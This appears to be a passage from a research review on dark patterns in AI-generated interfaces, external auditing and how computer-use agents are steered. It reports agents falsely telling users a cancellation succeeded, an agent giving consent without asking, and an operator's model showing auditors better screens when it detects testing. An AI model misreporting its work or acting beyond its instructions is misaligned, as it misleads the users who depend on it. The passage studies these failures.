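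Checks can easily interrupt people too often. Weng's prototype flags any command it cannot fully inspect, and it flagged 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use. Payments are much simpler than computer commands, so a payment card shouldn't need to interrupt people nearly as often. But the same approach might interrupt them that often if it covered everything a generated interface can do, such as changing settings or sharing files.

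There is less evidence on how well people spot a false screen, and none of it involves payments in a generated interface. People struggled to tell NeuralOS from a real desktop even though they could see both and knew to look for a difference. A customer in a store sees only one screen and is thinking about what to buy. In *SusBench*, people often left preselected options in place, but they were using web pages rather than a generated interface. Neither study tested whether people notice a wrong amount on a confirmation screen.

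The designs mostly assume an attentive user. Shuang and colleagues assume that people check that a number they have just typed appears correctly. That is plausible, but less so for a price the interface filled in. Irshad and colleagues used a simulated user to answer the cards, so their 0% applies to someone who reads every card and responds correctly. Weng explicitly leaves out whether people understand what they approve.

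Unlike a paper form, a screen can change while the customer is reading it. Shuang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not perceive an image that appears for less than half a second. NeuralOS draws nine frames in that time, so a price could change and change back without the customer noticing. A confirmation screen should therefore stay unchanged until the customer answers.

A limit that the customer signs in advance seems to protect against large errors better than another confirmation dialog would, because it works even when nobody is paying attention, though it does little to prevent small errors.

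### Harm without a false transaction

Even a perfect binding covers only the pending action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to something the user has forbidden. A customer who wanted to spend no more than €100 could approve ten correct payments of €50 and spend €500. The paper proposes showing the combined consequence of the pending action and the earlier ones, which requires a trustworthy record of the earlier actions.

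A binding also doesn't prevent false claims from persuading a customer to buy. Suppose a coat costs €85 and the screen falsely claims that this is its lowest price of the year. The customer agrees to pay €85, the bank confirms €85, and the merchant's signed checkout contains the same coat at the same price. Every check passes, even though the customer bought the coat because of a false claim.

Users often act on a generated screen without sending a request that a bank or merchant could check. For example, someone might follow a generated diagram and pour coolant into the brake fluid reservoir, or see an inflated price and decide not to buy.

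Subscriptions are especially hard to protect. Under the EU rule, the bank must authenticate the customer at the start of a series of equal payments to the same payee, but it may let later payments through without asking again. If the generated screen then leaves out "Cancel subscription" or draws it too faintly to read, the payments continue. None of these safeguards would detect the problem, because the customer approved the first payment and never managed to send a request to cancel.

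## How auditors can test an interface from outside

An auditor can test whether customers can cancel a subscription by opening an account, trying to cancel and recording what happens. This doesn't require the operator's prompts, logs or model, which researchers and consumer groups rarely get to see. Auditors have tested ordinary websites from outside for years, although much of their work has relied on page code.

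### How the 2019 crawl worked

For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur's team began with a list of 361,102 popular websites. Software picked out the shopping sites, and a language filter narrowed these to the 19,455 in English. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, then found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of those sites.

Another crawler acted like a customer, choosing options such as size and colour, adding the product to the cart and trying to continue to the checkout. It reached the checkout for 66 of 100 test pages. It also split each page into short pieces of text, about 13 million in all. Removing duplicates left about 1.3 million, which software sorted into 10,277 clusters of similar wording. A researcher scanned the clusters and kept 1,768 for closer study. The team checked these against screenshots and the live sites, and found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites.

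The team also checked which of those patterns were deceptive by having the crawler revisit the relevant sites every four hours for five days. Repeated visits can reveal a countdown that keeps restarting and therefore does not mark a real deadline. The team identified 234 deceptive instances on 183 sites.

Most of the automated steps needed the site's code. The crawler used web addresses to find product pages, and it recognised "Add to cart" buttons by scoring HTML elements on their wording, size and colour. It used the page's structure to divide up the text, and it caught messages that appeared later by monitoring the browser's reports of DOM changes. The screenshots mainly helped the researchers. To repeat the crawl on a model-rendered store, an auditor would need software that finds buttons in a picture and reads text from pixels. Such software exists, but its misreadings would add a source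 of error.

The clustering and the repeat visits would be harder to adapt. Removing duplicates shrank the data by 90%, partly because shops use many of the same phrases, but a model may word the same message differently each time. The repeat visits worked because a shop's page normally stays the same until someone changes it. If a generated store shows a countdown on Monday and none on Tuesday, the offer may have ended, or the model may have drawn a different page.

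The crawl also missed a lot even on ordinary sites, because the analysis covered only text. It found just 25 cases of sites using visual style to steer customers, and the team describes its totals as lower bounds.

### What a screenshot can reveal

Later tools analyze an image of the interface. Rossi and Parkin (2026) review several in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*. AidUI combines computer vision, text analysis and rules, while DeceptiLens and DPGuard use language models that can interpret images. Tools like these could examine a generated screen much as they examine a web page, although a benchmark that Rossi and Parkin cite revealed gaps in the tools' coverage.

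A classifier could detect from one screenshot that "Keep my plan" is huge and "Continue cancelling" is faint. But an auditor has to operate the interface to find out that "Continue cancelling" leads to another page of offers, or that the countdown starts again the next day. A computer-use agent can operate it using only screenshots.

### An agent that asks data brokers for its file

*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) is the most relevant test of this approach. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, and California law lets people request the data a broker holds on them. The team studied how 456 brokers' websites handle these requests. For 100 of the sites, a person in California went through the process, stopping before the final submission, and human annotators labelled the dark patterns. A GPT-5 agent then attempted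 the same task using screenshots and the DOM.

With its best prompt, the agent was right 86.7% of the time about whether a pattern was present. The table gives its precision (the share of its reports that matched the human labels) and its recall (the share of the human-labelled patterns it found) for five of the eight patterns tested.

| Pattern | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | A separate form for each email address or device | 95.2% | 90.9% |
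| Visual prominence | Something irrelevant outshines the privacy controls | 84.0% | 100% |
| Conflicting information | One page accepts requests by email, another only by web form | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Privacy maze | Several pages each give part of the instructions | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Hidden information | A section on privacy rights omits a way to submit a request | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The agent did best when all the evidence was on one screen. In a privacy maze, every page may be accurate and clearly laid out, but users have to visit all of them to complete the task. To recognise the maze, an agent has to remember what each page left out. Sun and colleagues suspect that the agent lost some of this information when it compressed its record of earlier pages.

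If one screen of a generated interface offers cancellation by email and the next requires a phone call, the operator may have wanted an obstacle, or the model may have failed to keep the screens consistent. An auditor can't tell which from a single session. If the contradiction appears in most sessions and always makes cancelling harder, accidental inconsistency becomes a poor explanation.

Accuracy may be lower elsewhere, because the best prompt included worked examples, many of them based on the same 100 brokers that the team used for testing. When the prompt contained only the task and definitions of the patterns, accuracy was 70.8%. The human labels also involved judgement. The two annotators agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa rose to 0.74 after they discussed their differences.

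The accuracy figures also exclude tasks that the agent failed to complete. It completed 87% of the 100 labelled cases and 79% of the other 356, although the agent software marked 95% and 89% as successful. If the unfinished cases contained dark patterns at the same rate as the rest, the agent found about 65% of the patterns on the labelled sites (its overall recall of 74.4% multiplied by the 87% completion rate).

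About half of the failures came from unstable automation, such as browser crashes, or from security barriers such as CAPTCHAs. In another 24.4%, the agent reached a form but did not reveal all of its fields, and in 10.1% it never found how to make a request. Sun and colleagues cautiously counted these last cases as agent failures but acknowledged that some might be dark patterns. The results may therefore omit the interfaces that hide the request process most effectively.

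### Fixed rules against agents that press the keys

Accessibility testing offers a more direct comparison between reading code and operating a page. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared axe-core, a widely used program that applies fixed rules to a web page, with agents that each investigated one accessibility requirement. The agents could read the DOM, press keys, click on controls and take screenshots. The test used saved copies of 24 pages from 11 scholarly platforms and consisted of 250 questions about whether a page met a requirement. Professional audits had reported problems in 78 of these cases.

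| Method | Problems found, out of 78 | Reports that the audits did not support | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 28 | 3 | 36% | 90% |
| A model given a screenshot and the accessibility tree | 52 | 33 | 67% | 61% |
| Agents operating the page | 67 | 53 | 86% | 56% |

The agents' advantage was clearest for keyboard use. They found nine of the ten problems in which keyboard users could not reach, operate or leave part of the interface, while the other two methods in the table found none. An agent can discover such a trap by pressing Tab repeatedly and watching where the selection goes. This could also work on a generated screen if the model draws the selection visibly.

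The 53 apparent false alarms are harder to interpret. The audits listed problems but did not certify that everything else was fine, so Mishra and colleagues had to assume that anything unlisted was not a problem. They later reviewed the 53 and flagged 27 as possibly real. If all 27 were real, the agents' precision would rise from 56% to 78%, but nobody has checked them independently.

Better tools can reduce false alarms. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent detailed written criteria and 46 tools for inspecting and operating a page. On 197 elements from real web pages, the agent found 79.0% of the problems with a precision of 93.1%. Two general-purpose web agents with the same criteria but without those tools found only 36.0% and 22.2%, at a precision of about 77%. Many of the tools read the page's markup, so they would not work on a model-rendered interface,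 but an auditor could still use those that press keys or compare pictures.

Agents also do much better when told where to look. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Browser Agents Detect Accessibility Issues?*, tested GPT-5.5 on problems with keyboard focus, such as a page that doesn't show which button is selected. It found 81% of them when the prompt named both the control and the check, 31% when it named only the check, and 10% when it gave only the general category. After reviewers repaired the problems, GPT-5.5 reported no issue 98% of the time. This suggests giving an agent a specific job, such as "try to cancel, and record the size of every link that continues the cancellation", rather than just asking it to look for manipulation.

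A checker that examines only code has little to work with when a web page shows its whole interface on one canvas, as NeuralOS's demo does. *Be Wary of Accessibility Guarantees from Anyone* (Roselli, 2025) describes someone who wanted to test a canvas page but had only a tool that inspects the DOM, so the tool couldn't help. An organisation that ran such a tool might mistake a report with no violations for evidence that the interface is accessible.

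### Why 300 clean sessions may not be enough

Because a model samples each screen from a distribution, one clean session is weak evidence about the rest. If a false deadline appears in a share p of sessions, the chance that n independent sessions all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the deadline has a 1% chance of appearing in each session, the chance that an auditor misses it in all 300 sessions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For any other small probability p, the auditor needs about 3/p sessions to have the same chance. If the deadline appeared in 0.5% of sessions, an auditor who ran 300 would miss it 22% of the time.

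The problem is much worse when the deadline is shown only to a small group. Suppose it appears only to customers who have recently tried to cancel, in 1% of their sessions, and they are 1% of all users. It then appears in one session in 10,000, and an auditor who samples users at random needs about 30,000 sessions to be likely to see it.

| What the auditor does | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of detection |
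|---|---|
| Looks for a pattern in 1% of all sessions | About 300 |
| Does the same with a checker that recognises only 40.5% of cases | About 740 |
| Looks for a pattern in 1% of sessions for 1% of users, sampling at random | About 30,000 |
| Looks for that pattern using only accounts in the affected group | About 300 |

The second row uses the agent's recall for hidden information in the data-broker study. If a checker has recall r, the auditor needs about 3/(pr) sessions, assuming the checker's misses are independent.

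Checking the results by hand is a larger obstacle than money. Sun and colleagues' agent cost about $0.52 per broker, so at the same price 300 sessions would cost $156 and 30,000 would cost $15,600. InterA11y's precision of 93.1% comes from a test in which more than half of the elements had a real problem, and it corresponds to false alarms on about 7% of the clean ones. If a dark-pattern checker did equally well and made one judgement per session, 300 sessions with three real cases would produce about 23 flags, which a person could review in an afternoon. With three real cases in 30,000 sessions, the reviewer would have to find two or three of them among about 2,100 false alarms.

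The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent and come from the same distribution. If an operator stores a screen and shows it again, as Google's prototype can, 300 visits may amount to far fewer independent samples. If the operator updates the model halfway through the audit, the auditor has tested two interfaces, each with fewer than 300 sessions. The auditor also has to define p for a particular task, because sessions spent browsing coats don't test cancellation.

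An AI auditor adds some randomness of its own. When Mishra and colleagues ran the same agents twice on the same saved pages, the verdicts matched in 241 of 250 cases. The nine differences therefore came from the agents. An auditor of a generated interface should save every frame so that someone can judge the same screens again.

Auditors can measure what a checker misses by planting problems for it to find. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent build 879 working imitations of popular websites, then produce 1,707 versions with deliberate usability defects. Planted defects also need checking, so three of the researchers examined 47 of the sites without knowing which versions had defects. For 75% of those sites, all three agreed that the defective version was less usable. Auditors should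 be able to do something similar with NeuralOS, which learned to run a game from fabricated recordings and could presumably learn to draw a fake countdown the same way. Nobody appears to have tried this, so there is no good estimate of how many dark patterns an agent would catch from pixels alone.

### Scoring screens that no designer has seen

Designers of generated interfaces have a similar sampling problem, because they can't review every screen their product will show. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) observes that most research on these interfaces measures the code or whether it works, or relies on a few people rating a small set of screens. In *GUIDE*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead treat the interface as a distribution that designers can observe only through samples, and try to shift the whole distribution towards what the designer wants.

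A designer using GUIDE asks for a screen, receives eight versions, chooses one and corrects it. The system uses the corrections to revise its written design instructions and to adjust a model that scores later screens. The score of a screenshot x against a set of reference screens R is

s(x, R) = α · cos(g(x), z_R) − c

Here g(x) is a list of numbers that represents the screenshot's visual style, and z_R is the same kind of list for the reference screens, initially an average. The cosine is higher when the two styles are more alike, and the constants α and c set the scale. In use, the system generates eight candidates and shows the one with the highest score.

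GUIDE's scorer needs only screenshots, so it could also score a model-rendered screen, although GUIDE's generator writes HTML. Lee and colleagues trained the scorer on screens from real apps and tested it on apps it had not seen. When one of two screens came from the right app and the other from a different app, it chose correctly 91.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72.7% when the researchers gradually mixed one app's style into another's. In a separate study, 12 designers corrected the system over four rounds and then preferred its screens to the uncorrected version's in 61.5% of comparisons, a modest improvement.

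GUIDE measures whether a screen fits the designer's intended style, not whether it misleads users, so a fake countdown in the company's own font and colours could score very well. An auditor might try replacing the reference screens with examples of fair cancellation pages. But GUIDE is less accurate on mixed styles, which suggests it might still miss a dark pattern that depends on a small change, such as a paler link.

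Auditors need to test the finished service, because tests of the underlying model alone would miss the effect of the step that picks the best of eight. If that step favours screens with prominent "Upgrade" buttons, customers will see those buttons more often than the model usually draws them.

### Test personas and donated recordings

The last row of the sampling table holds only if the auditor can get accounts in the affected group. One way to get them is to create test personas, which are accounts with chosen characteristics such as a location, an age, a purchase history or a habit of hovering over "Cancel subscription". Mathur's team ran its crawls from the Princeton campus, so it would have missed anything that the shops showed only to visitors elsewhere. In the data-broker study, the annotator worked from California partly to avoid such differences between locations.

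Personas reduce the number of sessions only if the auditor guesses the right group. Testing 100 possible groups with 300 sessions each takes 30,000 sessions again. A complaint from a customer or former employee could save an auditor a lot of work.

Comparing personas also requires more than one session with each. On an ordinary website, if two accounts differ only in age and see different prices, the auditor has reason to investigate. In a generated interface, even identical accounts may see different screens, so the auditor has to compare rates across sessions. If a false deadline appears in 1% of one persona's sessions and 3% of another's, the auditor needs roughly 770 sessions with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

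Personas may still be unconvincing as customers, because a new account has no real history and an agent doesn't get tired or upset. Real users could instead donate recordings of their own sessions, including the frames, clicks and times. If 10,000 volunteers each contributed three sessions, a group that made up 1% of them would supply 300 sessions, even if the auditor had never thought of testing that group.

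Volunteers who record their screens are not a random sample. Someone who has just been bereaved, for example, is unlikely to install recording software for a research project. The recordings may show names, addresses and bank details as pixels, so software would have to find and cover private information in every frame without hiding the evidence. A volunteer could also fake a recording with an image model, so a single dramatic example is weak evidence unless other people's recordings or the operator's records support it.

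### A model that behaves differently when tested

An operator could also recognise auditors and show them better screens. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected when its diesel cars were being tested for emissions and reduced their pollution during the test. In a generated interface, a short instruction in the prompt might be enough, such as "If the visitor seems to be a researcher, show a plain cancellation page." An auditor without access to the prompt would see only the plain page.

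Websites can already detect some automated visitors, which is why CAPTCHAs stopped Sun and colleagues' agent on some sites. The team chose not to disguise the agent or route it through other people's connections, because doing so could violate websites' safeguards. This rule is reasonable for researchers, but it makes their audits easy for a dishonest operator to spot.

The interface could also behave differently without anyone intending it. NeuralOS initially closed windows too soon because of how an agent had moved the mouse in training, so an agent that jumps straight to each button may get different screens from a person who moves the mouse less directly. Scripts that imitate human movement might help, but an auditor would have to check that they did.

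Auditors can test for this using recordings donated by real customers. Suppose a false deadline appears in 3% of the customers' sessions and in none of an auditor's 300. If the auditor's sessions had the same 3% rate, the chance of seeing no false deadlines would be 0.97³⁰⁰, or about one in 10,000. The auditor could then be fairly confident that the two groups were seeing different things, but not that the operator was cheating, because the customers may have had older accounts or used the store on different days.

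### What regulators need from an automated audit

Researchers often say that their detection tools could help regulators, but have rarely asked regulators what they need. Between January and April 2025, Rossi and Parkin interviewed nine people in the European Union who worked in or alongside regulation, including staff of consumer protection and data protection agencies. Nine people can't represent every agency, but their answers suggest that better classifiers may not be the main thing regulators lack.

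The practitioners wanted evidence that an interface had broken a particular legal provision. A useful report would identify which choice the screen obscured, which rule requires that choice to be clear, and why the screen failed to meet it. A result such as "Visual prominence: 84% precision" doesn't provide this. The practitioners also needed to explain and defend each step of an investigation, which is difficult if the main evidence is a verdict from a language model that might give a different answer if asked again.

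Agencies can pursue only a few cases, so finding more suspicious websites doesn't necessarily lead to more enforcement. According to the interviews, software could make other work easier, such as collecting data in a traceable way and finding deceptive behaviour that isn't immediately visible on the screen. Traceable collection probably matters most for a generated interface, because the regulator can't find the same screen again.

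An audit file for one session would need to include every frame and input in order, the time, the account's characteristics and any version number the operator discloses. The record of the whole audit would need to include the number of sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong, and the rule for choosing them. Otherwise the operator could reasonably object that the auditor had kept trying until the model made a mistake.

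Suppose an auditor finds false deadlines in 3 of 300 sessions. The best estimate of the rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Across a million sessions, that is about 2,000 to 29,000 with a false deadline. That range is wide for calculating a fine, but the three recordings may be enough for a regulator to open a case and demand the operator's records.

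## Computer-use agents that read the screen for us

Customers, like auditors, can send an agent to an interface. A customer can tell a computer-use agent to cancel a subscription and never look at the cancellation pages. The agent reads the screen on the customer's behalf, so the customer misses anything the agent overlooks.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle common to popular web agents. The agent observes the page, puts its observations into a prompt together with the user's goal, gets the next step from a language model, and carries out that step by clicking, scrolling or typing. Then it observes the page again. The agent has much less to observe in a model-rendered interface than on an ordinary website.

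### What an agent has to go on

An agent that reads the HTML or the accessibility tree can choose its target from a list of elements, but a screenshot contains no such list. In a method called set-of-marks, software draws numbered boxes around the controls on a screenshot, and the model answers with a number. In the simplest method, the model gets an unmarked screenshot and answers with coordinates, such as 412 pixels across and 630 down.

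| Input | How the agent picks its target | When only pixels exist |
|---|---|---|
| DOM text | An element in the page's code | Lost |
| Accessibility tree | An entry in the tree | Lost, unless the operator supplies a tree |
| Screenshot with numbered marks | The number on a box | Works only if a vision model can place the boxes |
| Unmarked screenshot | Coordinates | Works |

Without code behind the screen, an agent also loses evidence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested agents by changing the destination of the link they needed to click next. The change was visible in the accessibility tree but not in the screenshot, so an agent with only pixels could not have detected it. However, the agents in this test received both, and the one running on GPT-5.1 still consistently missed the redirection, even with written safety rules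 in its prompt.

Finding a button in a picture no longer seems to be the main difficulty, at least on ordinary pages. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) included an agent that clicked by coordinates and completed 98.7% of its tasks on pages without any tricks. An agent can miss a button and try again within a task, so this score doesn't measure the accuracy of a single click. On a model-rendered interface, even an accurate click may fail because the renderer misinterprets it. The image generators in *GUI-GenBench* did far worse when they received an action as a position than as a description.

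The form of the input also affects which tricks work. In *SusBench*, Guo and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 in two agents. One, Browser Use, received marked screenshots and the page's HTML elements, while the other received only screenshots. Browser Use avoided 93.1% of pop-up advertisements and 46.7% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. The screenshot-only agent avoided 65.5% of the pop-ups and 83.9% of the disguised advertisements.

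The recorded sessions suggest why. Browser Use drew a box around the hard-to-see close button on some pop-ups. On a Starbucks page, it also drew a box around a fake checkout button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it, so the model may have taken the button for the real one. Each of these rates is based on only about 30 cases, and the differences between agents were not statistically significant for any type of dark pattern. If the differences are real, an agent on a model-rendered interface would be relatively good at noticing a label near a button and relatively bad at finding a faint "x".

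### Seven hundred tasks with a trap in each

*DECEPTICON* is a set of 700 web tasks, each with one dark pattern that the agent can avoid while still doing what the user asked. For example, the user wants a bouquet for under $30, and premium shipping is already ticked on the page. A language model built the websites for 600 of the tasks, and people checked the results and rejected almost 70%. The other 100 tasks use saved copies of real websites.

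Every generated task also has a control page, identical but without the dark pattern. Cuvin and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each task, with up to 15 steps per attempt. They counted an agent as steered if the dark pattern achieved its purpose, whether or not the agent also finished the task.

On the control pages, all six agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. With dark patterns, success fell to between 19.6% and 36.5%, and the patterns steered the agents in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts. The rates on the real websites were similar. The team also recruited 200 people who did not know that the pages contained dark patterns. On the generated tasks, the patterns steered these participants in 31.0% of attempts, and the participants completed 81.0%.

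| Dark pattern | Agents steered (lowest to highest) | People steered |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| Social proof | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Obstruction | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Forced action | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |

People did worst on sneaking, where one agent slightly outperformed them. The gap between people and agents was largest for social proof, such as a claim that many other customers are looking at a product. Most people ignored such claims, while most agents treated them as information.

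More surprisingly, larger models did worse. In the Qwen-2.5-VL family, dark patterns worked in 38.5% of attempts against the model with 3 billion parameters and 73.7% against the one with 72 billion. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%. For OpenAI's o3, more reasoning made no difference.

Part of this trend may come from small models failing before a dark pattern can affect them. For example, an agent that never reaches the checkout can't be tricked into buying premium shipping. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks, and in at least 49.8% of its attempts it neither finished nor triggered the dark pattern. For Gemini with little reasoning, that share was at least 46%.

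But one example suggests that long reasoning can do harm directly. A user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up announced that Air Fryer B would soon be gone forever. When limited to 256 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose a different air fryer. With a limit of 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B. Agents also sometimes recognised a trick and still fell for it. One correctly identified a question with a double negative as deceptive, worked through the logic, and then gave the answer that shared the user's data.

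Cuvin and colleagues tested two defences. Putting definitions and examples of dark patterns in the agent's prompt made the patterns 12% less effective on average. Adding a guardrail, a separate model that inspected each page and flagged suspicious elements, made them 28.6% less effective. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.4% with no defence to 42.6% with the prompt and 58.3% with the guardrail. These gains are useful, but people had a success rate of 81.0% with no defence.

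### Why other tests found less trouble

Guo and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion. They inserted 123 dark patterns into 55 live websites, wrote 313 tasks around them, and compared five agents with 29 people. The dark patterns steered the people in 32.5% of cases and the agents in 31.7% to 37.6%, with no detectable difference overall.

| | *DECEPTICON* | *SusBench* | *TrickyArena* |
|---|---|---|---|
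| Websites | Generated sites and saved copies of real ones | 55 live sites with inserted patterns | Four purpose-built sites |
| Size | 700 tasks | 313 tasks | 88 combinations of a task and one pattern |
| Agents steered | 59.6–78.5% on generated tasks | 31.7–37.6% | 12.1–72.3% |
| People steered | 31.0% on generated tasks | 32.5% | No human group |

The human results in *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench* are almost the same, so the traps were probably about equally hard for people. The agents also used some of the same models, including GPT-5, which was steered more than twice as often in *DECEPTICON* (70.8%) as in *SusBench* (31.7%), so the age of the models can't explain the gap.

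The content of the traps probably explains more of it. In *SusBench*, agents and people avoided about 93% of the fake social proof, which encouraged them to accept something they had not asked for, such as a free trial. An agent can ignore such an offer because it is irrelevant to the task. But when the task is to buy the best air fryer, a claim about popularity looks like evidence, and the agent has to decide whether to believe it. *SusBench* also has no category for obstruction, where *DECEPTICON*'s agents did worst. The hardest category in *SusBench* was hidden information, such as a fee that appeared only after a click, which agents and people avoided 11% of the time.

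An agent's susceptibility to dark patterns also depends on the software around the model. For *TrickyArena*, Ersoy and colleagues built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, with dark patterns they could switch on and off. They tested six agents, all using GPT-4o. The average susceptibility rate was 41%, ranging from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern. This sixfold range among agents that share a model is hard to reconcile with Cuvin and colleagues' earlier conclusion that susceptibility depends mainly on the underlying model.

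Much of that range reflects differences in competence. Agent-E avoided the dark pattern but failed the task in 66.3% of its attempts. Browser Use did so in only 17.0%, and was steered in 69.3%. But competence can't be the whole explanation, because even when the agents completed the task, the dark pattern worked about 77% of the time on Browser Use and 28% on Agent-E. Agent-E may have completed mostly the easier tasks, or its way of reading pages may have protected it.

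Most of the agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested both with and without vision were more susceptible and less successful when they could see the page. This is a concern for model-rendered interfaces, which an agent can read only through vision.

### Newer models and steering

The models in *DECEPTICON* date from 2025 or earlier, and later tests on other tasks suggest that its conclusion about size may not hold. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine online marketplaces with steering tactics that real ones use, such as sponsored listings, fees that appear late and preselected extras. Each request had exactly one best product. Across five families of models, agents bought that product in 78.6% of attempts without the steering and in 17.3% with it.

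Stronger models resisted the steering better. With all the steering switched on in the general store and reasoning effort set to low, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6-Sol in 51.7%. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate to 90.0%.

That resistance had limits. When the store had 2,112 products spread over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort fell from 90.0% without steering to zero with it. In all 50 attempts, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product that was not the best one. The steering involved no false information, only control over the order of the results. A generated storefront that reorders its products for each visitor would have the same control over what an agent sees.

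Liu (2026), in *SovereignPA-Bench*, also found that larger models served users more faithfully. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the share of bookings that met every requirement rose from 10% for the smallest to 82% for the largest dense model. But these agents dealt with a scripted platform through text commands, so the test provides little evidence of how well agents read pictures.

The nearest thing to a direct retest is of *TrickyArena*, which Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) ran with GPT-5.6-Luna in *Before Acting, Change the State*. Dark patterns worked in 29.5% of cases with one pattern and 54.4% with several. The first figure is lower than the original average of 41%, but it isn't clear evidence of progress because it comes from a single agent and the original agents differed enormously.

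An agent can also complete the task and still do something the user would object to, which a user who checks only for completion would miss. In *Visual Authority Drift*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had agents choose permissions on test pages. A broad permission might open a whole photo library to an app that needs one picture. When the page highlighted and preselected the broad option, an agent running on GPT6-Luna completed every task but chose the narrowest sufficient permission only 40% of the time. Two smaller Qwen models chose it 26% and 12% of the time.

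### Honest buttons, misleading charts

Dark patterns mostly work through controls, but a page can also mislead an agent through the evidence it displays, even when every button works as labelled. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) built 140 pairs of tasks in which an agent reads a chart on a dashboard, chooses an option on a form and submits it. The tasks in each pair differ only in the chart. One chart is fair, and the other has a misleading design, although a careful reader can still work out the right answer from it. The agents received screenshots and summaries of the page's state.

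Across 13 models, average success fell from 77.4% with fair charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on fair charts, at 87.1%, but dropped to 45.0% on misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on misleading charts, at 54.3%.

The form offered one option that the true data supported, one that matched the chart's trap, and one that was irrelevant. When an agent succeeded with the fair chart and failed with the misleading one, it chose the trap 89.4% of the time. The misleading charts therefore led agents towards particular wrong decisions, although the irrelevant option may also have been easier to rule out.

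Some agents recovered after misreading a chart. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater as the largest source, then listed surface water at 41.2% and groundwater at 29.8%, and corrected its choice before submitting. Warning six models to expect misleading charts raised their success on those charts only slightly, from 40.8% to 45.6%.

Display-action binding would not prevent these errors, because each agent submitted exactly the option it had chosen. In a model-rendered interface, a chart can also mislead by accident. If the renderer draws one bar too tall, the agent has only the picture to rely on, whereas on an ordinary web page it might find the underlying number in the code.

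### What a human supervisor adds

Having a person watch the agent is an obvious precaution. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared agents working alone, people working alone and people supervising an agent, using 16 types of dark pattern. In a watch mode, supervisors could follow the agent's steps, take control and hand it back.

Supervision helped avoid dark patterns, but some still got past both the agent and the person. Agents often failed to notice a manipulation, or noticed it but put finishing the task first. In one case, an agent running on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. Without asking the user, it ticked a box consenting to personalised advertising, which it wrongly thought was required. A supervisor can veto a step like that only if they notice the box in time.

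People working alone failed for different reasons, mainly habit and mental shortcuts. Among supervisors, Tang and colleagues describe attentional tunnelling, in which people's focus narrows and they miss other parts of the screen. Supervisors also had more to keep in mind because they were following both the page and the agent, and they had limited controls for intervening. A generated interface would probably make supervision harder, because the layout may be new at every step and a supervisor can't rely on knowing where the total or the "decline" link will be.

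Supervisors may also keep their ordinary browsing habits. In interviews after the *SusBench* tasks, people described closing pop-ups by reflex and barely reading the text. That works well against an unwanted advertisement but badly against a preselected option, which takes effect unless someone deselects it.

A customer who does not watch the screen depends on the agent's report, which may be false. Liu had agents try to cancel subscriptions on a platform that put up obstacles such as retention offers, an option to pause and an exit survey. The agents failed in 440 attempts, and in 184 of those (42%) they told the user that they had succeeded. On an interface drawn by a model, an agent could also read the screen correctly and still give a false report, if the model drew "Cancelled" when nothing had been cancelled.

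In Liu's test, no agent accepted an offer when users had said beforehand that they did not want any. Without that instruction, four of the 17 models accepted offers or pauses. A clear instruction given in advance can work even when nobody is watching the agent.

### Asking a second model to check the screen

If people can't watch every step, a second model could. The case for this depends on how often both models miss the same thing. Suppose the agent misses a share *a* of the traps and the checker misses a share *b*. The share that gets past both is

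P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and two models that each miss 30% of traps will both miss only 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 19.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 30%, and the checker adds nothing except cost.

Errors can be correlated even between models from different companies, because some traps are hard for all of them. If the nine types of dark pattern in *SusBench* were equally common, its results imply that Browser Use would miss about 29% of the patterns with GPT-5 and about 33% with Claude Sonnet 4. If all their errors were independent, both models would miss the same pattern 9.6% of the time. But both missed more than 90% of the hidden information and more than 60% of the preselected options. Even if their errors were independent within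 each type, both would miss the same pattern about 19% of the time, twice as often.

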